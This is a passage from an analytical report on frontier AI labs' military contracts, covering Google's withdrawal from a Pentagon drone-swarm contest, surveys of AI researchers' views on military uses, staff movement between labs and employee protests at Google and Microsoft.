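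But Anthropic's own boundary, that a human could monitor and stop the swarm, has a similar weakness. If all twelve drones pick separate targets 400 meters away and fly at them at 20 meters per second, the operator has 20 seconds to intervene, less than two seconds per target. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that chooses and attacks targets by itself is autonomous even if someone could have stopped it. Anthropic's bid avoided this problem only if people kept control of targeting in practice, and other companies' software could have changed that later.

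### What Google's ethics review could judge

The evidence that an ethics review led Google to withdraw is good but incomplete. The records show that the review came before the decision but do not establish that it caused the decision. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that Google "decided not to pursue a bid" so it could focus on work where its models are most effective, and did not address questions about the review. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the report that Google had already submitted a winning proposal, and Google had found the resources to bid only a few weeks earlier. The review probably mattered, although managers could have been as worried about bad publicity as about ethics.

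Google's reviewers could read who sponsored the contest, that the software was meant to increase lethality, and that the last phase ended in "termination". They could also compare the project with Google's principles and ask what the company's own engineers would build. But companies had only twelve days to apply, and Google withdrew seventeen days after applications closed, so its review may well have finished after it submitted its bid. Reviewing the project before bidding would have spared Google an awkward withdrawal.

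Google's general license, signed in April, covers "any lawful government purpose" and does not name a specific project that could be judged. A spokesperson defended the deal by saying that it provides access to Google's models but does not involve building "bespoke models" for the Pentagon. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* observed that Google's employees had asked for a different limit. The distinction keeps Google's engineers from building a weapon to order, but a military programmer could still ask Gemini to translate orders for a drone swarm, the same kind of work that Google had just declined.

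OpenAI's position is similar. In March, Sam Altman told staff that the company can't weigh in on individual uses of its technology, such as whether a particular military operation is good or bad, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2. That is a sensible limit on a supplier's role in a war, but it also means reviewers have to raise objections before the company signs a contract, when they know least about how the military will use the model.

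A lab can review a specific project and still reach the wrong answer, and two labs can disagree about the same project. Anthropic bid in the Pentagon's swarm contest because it judged that its proposal respected its red line and would help with developing and testing the technology, while Google pulled out. The two companies' published rules would probably have led people to expect the reverse, since Google had deleted its ban on weapons a year earlier and Anthropic was risking its government business to keep a limit on them.

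Secrecy limited the review's effect at Google. The public learned of the withdrawal only on April 28, eleven weeks later and the same day as news of the classified agreement. Alex Turner and his colleagues had spent much of that time asking Google to set limits on military work. They could have cited the withdrawal as a precedent if the company had announced it.

A lab could keep some of this power under a general license by requiring a separate agreement before the military connects its model to a weapon. OpenAI says it already has such an arrangement for military intelligence agencies. The Pentagon would probably resist a similar requirement for weapons, since it would give the lab something close to a veto. But a separate agreement would give reviewers a specific system to examine, as the swarm contest did.

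## What AI workers think of military work, and who joins and leaves

Petitions and resignations come from people with strong opinions, so they reveal little about the colleagues who did nothing. Surveys include some of those colleagues, and they suggest that AI workers object far more to some military uses than to others. Staffing records show where people went but rarely why, and they contain little evidence that many people have changed jobs over military work.

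### What the surveys asked

After the protests over Project Maven, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wanted to know whether the rest of the industry shared the protesters' views. Between March and May 2020 they emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at AI companies in six US cities, and only 160 (4 percent) replied. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reported that 38 percent of respondents felt positive about working on an AI project funded by the Pentagon, nearly 40 percent were neutral and less than a quarter were negative.

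The researchers also gave each person one imaginary contract, chosen at random, and asked whether they would work on it. Of those given a contract to predict extreme weather for US disaster relief, 86 percent were willing, compared with 42 percent (eight of 19 people) of those given one for augmented-reality headsets to make US soldiers more effective in battle. The groups were so small that, even with a perfect random sample, the true figure for the headsets could be anywhere from about 23 to 64 percent. The gap is probably real, but a headset is not a weapon, so the answers are weak evidence of whether people would work on software that picks targets.

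In the fall of 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 3,030 they contacted, 524 (17 percent) completed at least part of the survey. Each respondent saw two of three military uses of AI and said whether they would support or oppose researchers in their country working on them. Only 6 percent strongly opposed work on logistics, compared with 20 percent for surveillance tools and 58 percent for lethal autonomous weapons. Researchers working in the United States also had much less trust than the American public in the US military to develop AI in the public interest. On a scale from 0 to 3, their average rating was 0.73, compared with 1.56 for the public.

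The think tank RAND surveyed software engineers in 2021, including graduates of top universities and staff of Silicon Valley companies and defense contractors. It got replies from 1,178 people, only 1.1 percent of those it invited. According to a later comparison by CSET, 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. Respondents were "overwhelmingly comfortable" with protective uses, which included shooting down unmanned weapons. Engineers therefore seem least likely to resist military projects like OpenAI's work with Anduril on defending troops against drones, although some OpenAI staff objected to that work.

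| Proposed use | Result | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Military logistics | 6% strongly opposed | Zhang and colleagues |
| Weather prediction for US disaster relief | 86% willing to work on it | Aiken and colleagues |
| Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | 20% strongly opposed | Zhang and colleagues |
| Battlefield headsets for US soldiers | 42% willing to work on it | Aiken and colleagues |
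| Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% strongly opposed | Zhang and colleagues |
| Lethal force without supervision | 71% uncomfortable | RAND, as reported by CSET |

The percentages in the table aren't comparable from row to row, because opposing other people's work, feeling uncomfortable and refusing a job are different things. But the order is similar in all three surveys, and low response rates are unlikely to have produced it, though they could easily have distorted the overall level of support. An engineer who despises the Pentagon might delete the invitation or be especially keen to answer it. RAND's invitation email named the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center as the study's funder, which could have had either effect. Georgetown's researchers tested an invitation without references to defense and found no clear difference in how many people replied.

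The larger problem is that all three surveys predate ChatGPT. None concentrated on frontier labs, either. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) reported little research beyond individual cases on how ethical concerns affect AI companies' willingness to work with the Pentagon, and found only one study on the question, the Georgetown survey. No comparable survey of lab staff seems to have appeared since the disputes of early 2026.

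The old questions also don't fit the new contracts. Each covered one use, and the answers depended heavily on the use, but an "any lawful use" agreement covers logistics, surveillance and targeting together. A researcher who is happy to help with supply trucks but strongly opposes autonomous weapons can't support only part of the agreement, and nobody knows how such a person would answer a question about all of it.

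### Threatening to resign and resigning

Zhang and colleagues asked researchers who opposed a use of AI what they would do if their employer took it up. For lethal autonomous weapons, 31 percent of all the researchers said they would resign or threaten to, and 25 percent said they would speak out publicly. Less than 1 percent of the opponents said they would do nothing.

Only three DeepMind employees are publicly known to have resigned over military work in 2026. DeepMind had about 4,000 staff in 2024, judging by a petition from that summer. If 31 percent of them had acted, matching the share of surveyed researchers who said they would resign or threaten to, that would be 1,240 people. The comparison is a little unfair to the researchers, because Google signed a general license and did not announce an autonomous weapon. Some people may also have kept their word by threatening to resign in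 private. Still, survey respondents can say they would resign without risking a mortgage, a visa or unvested stock, and a gap this large suggests that managers can safely discount most such threats.

Milder objections, such as avoiding a project, are more believable. Three quarters of those who opposed work on autonomous weapons said they would avoid it themselves. In the Georgetown survey, avoiding the project was also the most common reaction to the battlefield contracts. Employees can easily do this at a company that keeps its military work in a separate unit, and it does the employer almost no harm.

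### Moves between the labs

Anthropic was attracting people from its rivals long before it refused the Pentagon's terms. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1 (Fortune, 2025). *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025) reported that 80 percent of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI. Some of this imbalance in moves between companies is to be expected, because a small company that is growing fast hires many people and has few to lose.

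The best figures for 2026 come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported that DeepMind hired about two researchers and engineers for each one who left in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 12 in the spring of 2023. In 2025 the ratio of hires to departures was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

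Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Objections to military work seem unlikely to have driven most of these moves, since more people went to Meta and OpenAI combined than to Anthropic. Meta had already opened its models to the US military, and OpenAI had signed its own classified agreement two months before Google did.

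Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of rivals' pay, the chance to own stock in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public, low morale, and frustration over Google's position in the AI race. Nolan's article does not mention military contracts among the reasons. Researchers also complained that DeepMind had moved from open-ended science to improving Gemini and had made publishing harder. Jeff Dean, the chief scientist whom Alex Turner had asked to lead a review body for military contracts, left to start a company called Discovery Loop. On the same afternoon, Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind. Neither move appears related to the Pentagon, but Dean and Hassabis were the two leaders on whom Turner's proposal most depended.

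There is slightly more evidence of an effect at OpenAI. Meghan Bobrowsky of the Wall Street Journal counted at least two senior people who cited values or principles when they resigned after the February agreement (reposted in Low, 2026, *Anthropic's Standoff With Pentagon Has Provided Talent War Advantage*). One, Caitlin Kalinowski, named the agreement as her reason. The other, Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research, left for Anthropic the day after OpenAI amended the deal. He praised Anthropic's "talent, research taste and values", but he also wanted to work with former colleagues and return to hands-on research, and the statement the Journal quoted does not mention the Pentagon. He may well have planned the move for weeks.

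Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credits the company's values for its low turnover. He said Anthropic lost only two people to Meta's recruiting drive in the summer of 2025, while OpenAI lost "several dozen". He has an obvious interest in that explanation. Anthropic also signed its own Pentagon agreement that summer, so a refusal to work for the military can't be why its employees stayed. More likely they stayed because they trusted its approach to safety in general. But Mrinank Sharma, an Anthropic safety researcher, left in early February 2026, partly because the company had changed a safety policy, according to the Journal.

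### Pay, share sales and layoffs

A researcher's move from DeepMind to Anthropic in May 2026 isn't enough to show why they moved. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms, but it also offered stock that might soon be worth a lot of money and was gaining on Google, and any of these could have mattered.

Stock can encourage employees to leave or to stay. An employee who has just sold shares can afford to resign on principle, while one who is waiting for shares to vest may put up with a military contract they dislike. Two months before its Pentagon deal, OpenAI stopped making new employees wait before any of their stock vested. If departures among recent hires then rose in the spring, the new rule could be part of the reason.

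Layoffs make quitting riskier. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) put hiring at twelve large technology companies, including Google's parent, at 25 percent below its 2019 level. This matters more for ordinary software engineers than for star researchers, because engineers may stay in jobs they object to when there are fewer others. Low turnover is therefore weak evidence that staff approve of military work.

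Ordinary departures would also hide small effects. SignalFire found that about 9 percent of engineers leave the large technology companies. If that is a yearly rate and it applied to DeepMind's 4,000 staff, about 360 would leave in a normal year. That total would often vary by 30 or more by chance, so 30 extra resignations over a military contract would be impossible to detect from the total.

A better test would compare Anthropic with OpenAI month by month. Both could offer stock before going public, and in the last week of February they responded to the same demand in opposite ways. If the dispute affected where people wanted to work, the share of Google's leavers who chose Anthropic over OpenAI should have risen in March. We can't check this with the published figures, because they cover a whole year, with months before and after the dispute combined. Application numbers would be better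 still, because they include people who weren't hired, but none of the labs seems to have published them. Even a clear rise in March would need to be interpreted carefully, because Anthropic was in the news every day.

### Officers in the labs and executives in the Army

People also move between the labs and the national security agencies. In June 2024, five months after dropping its ban on military uses, OpenAI added Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general who had led the NSA and Cyber Command, to its board. He also joined the board's safety and security committee. Caroline Zier, who has worked at the Pentagon, now leads OpenAI's work on limits to military use.

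A year after Nakasone's appointment, the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit called Detachment 201. They were Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; and Bob McGrew, who had run research at OpenAI. The Army wanted their advice on adopting technology.

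These commissions are awkward because an executive can advise the Army while his company is trying to sell to the military. OpenAI and Meta loosened their rules in 2024, before the commissions, so the commissions can't explain those changes. Executives who know how often their models make mistakes might also make the Army more careful. There is no public evidence that the unit has affected any lab's safety practice, for better or worse.

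Security clearances probably influence who does the daily military work more than workers' views on war do. Clearances normally require US citizenship. Of the Georgetown survey respondents who gave their citizenship, 19 percent were not US citizens, and many of DeepMind's London staff could not qualify either. So a lab that needs engineers for a classified network must choose from a narrower group. People who object to the work are also unlikely to go through a long background check to do it.

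Many of the people who put the labs' models to military use don't work for the labs, so they don't appear in the labs' staffing figures and can't sign employee petitions there. Miami Herald's *Anthropic Claude users stay the course at Defense Department* describes job advertisements on ClearanceJobs, a site for people with security clearances. Between 2022 and 2026, the contractor Leidos placed 1,225 advertisements for people with experience of Google's AI tools and 51 for people with experience of OpenAI's.

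### How a lab's opinion can shift when nobody's does

Suppose a lab with 1,000 employees signs a large military contract. At the time, 300 employees oppose military work, 500 are neutral and 200 support it, and nobody at the lab, including later hires, changes their mind. Each year 10 percent of the neutral employees and supporters leave for ordinary reasons, while 20 percent of opponents leave. The lab replaces everyone who leaves, but the contract has changed who applies, so only 10 percent of new hires are opponents, 50 percent are neutral and 40 percent are supporters.

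| | At signing | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | 300 | 253 | 215 | 184 |
| Neutral | 500 | 515 | 526 | 534 |
| Supportive | 200 | 232 | 259 | 282 |

In the first year, 60 of the 300 opponents leave and 13 of the 130 new hires are opponents, so the lab ends the year with 253 opponents. The lab starts with 100 more opponents than supporters, and after three years it has about 100 more supporters than opponents. If half of the opponents sign a petition, it gets 150 signatures at the start and 92 after three years. A manager could easily mistake this turnover for staff changing their minds.

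Only about 77 people in the example leave because of the contract, roughly 26 a year. Hiring accounts for much of the remaining change. If opponents had left no faster than anyone else but the lab had hired the same mix of people, it would still have had only 246 opponents at the end. The mix of views at a lab could therefore change a great deal even if almost nobody left in protest.

This matters more at the labs that are growing fastest. According to Zeki's figures, OpenAI's research and engineering staff have grown by about 97 percent a year since 2022, and Anthropic's by 152 percent. At those rates, about half of OpenAI's researchers and engineers have been there less than a year, as have about 60 percent of Anthropic's. Newcomers' views on military work will soon matter more than those of the people who left.

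The percentages in the example are invented, and no lab has published the real ones. Existing surveys are consistent with selection but don't prove it. Georgetown's respondents were more positive about Pentagon projects if they had worked for an employer that had them, and especially if they had worked on one directly. People who like the military may choose such jobs, or the work may have changed their minds, because they met officers they respected or found the projects more mundane and less sinister than they had expected. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to survey the same people before they took the job and again a few years later.

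### What people from defense might bring

One reply is that three or four resignations can't change a lab of thousands, and that people with defense experience may be more careful than those they replace. Someone who has tested aircraft software will have seen how a rare fault can kill a crew, while most chatbot engineers have never worked on a product with that kind of risk.

People in national security don't seem complacent about AI. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 practitioners and policymakers, nearly half of whom serve or have served in the Defense Department. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, reported that dozens of them put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10 percent or more. The survey was small, and its participants may have been unusually interested in the subject. Mauro, in *What 111 National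 Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the institute wanted to learn how such people weigh the risks, including loss of control, against the strategic need to deploy AI. People who take those risks seriously may still decide to deploy it.

A lab's safety doesn't depend on how many of its staff dislike the military. A recruit from a weapons testing range could greatly improve how a lab measures rare failures, and Nakasone presumably knows more than most researchers about keeping spies away from model weights. But this expertise is mostly about making a system reliable and secure, and it doesn't help much in deciding whether the system should compile profiles of protesters. Someone who has spent a career in the national security agencies may be slower to see that as a problem. A lab could become better at testing and less willing to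 refuse such uses, and an average of its employees' opinions would not reveal either change.

According to Executive Gov's summary of RAND's survey, less than 2 percent of Silicon Valley engineers had served in the armed forces, compared with almost 20 percent of engineers at defense contractors. Hiring some veterans would probably help a lab understand how officers will use its models, but if veterans replaced its skeptics, the lab would lose the people most likely to ask what the models are for.

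### Protests over Israeli contracts at Google and Microsoft

Employers can also fire objectors. In April 2024 employees occupied Google offices in New York and California to protest Project Nimbus, the company's cloud contract with Israel. Google fired 28 employees within days, saying they had disrupted other people's work. It later fired more, for a total of about 50 by the organizers' count. The firings removed some of the most committed opponents of military work two years before Google's classified Pentagon agreement, and the employees who stayed knew about them, though any employer might discipline people for occupying an office.

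Microsoft also fired protesters. Hossam Nasr, an engineer on its Azure cloud service, helped start the group No Azure for Apartheid and organized a vigil on the company's campus in October 2024 for Palestinians killed in Gaza. He told In These Times, for its article *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, which is openly sympathetic to the protesters, that Microsoft fired him by phone the next day. The campaign continued after his firing.

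Microsoft later did part of what the protesters wanted. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Azure to store vast numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. In September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had cut off the unit's access to some storage and AI services. Microsoft kept its other business with the Israeli military, including cybersecurity work, and continued to fire employees who occupied its offices.

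Smith credited the Guardian's reporting, not the protests. Employees had kept raising the issue for more than a year, but Microsoft acted only after journalists identified a specific unit and use that it could check. Microsoft had a rule to apply, which bars customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. It also controlled the service, so it could switch it off.

Google's employees could hardly repeat this with the Pentagon. If a newspaper revealed a lawful but alarming use of Gemini on a classified network, the terms Google accepted in April would give the company little basis for ending the responsible office's access.
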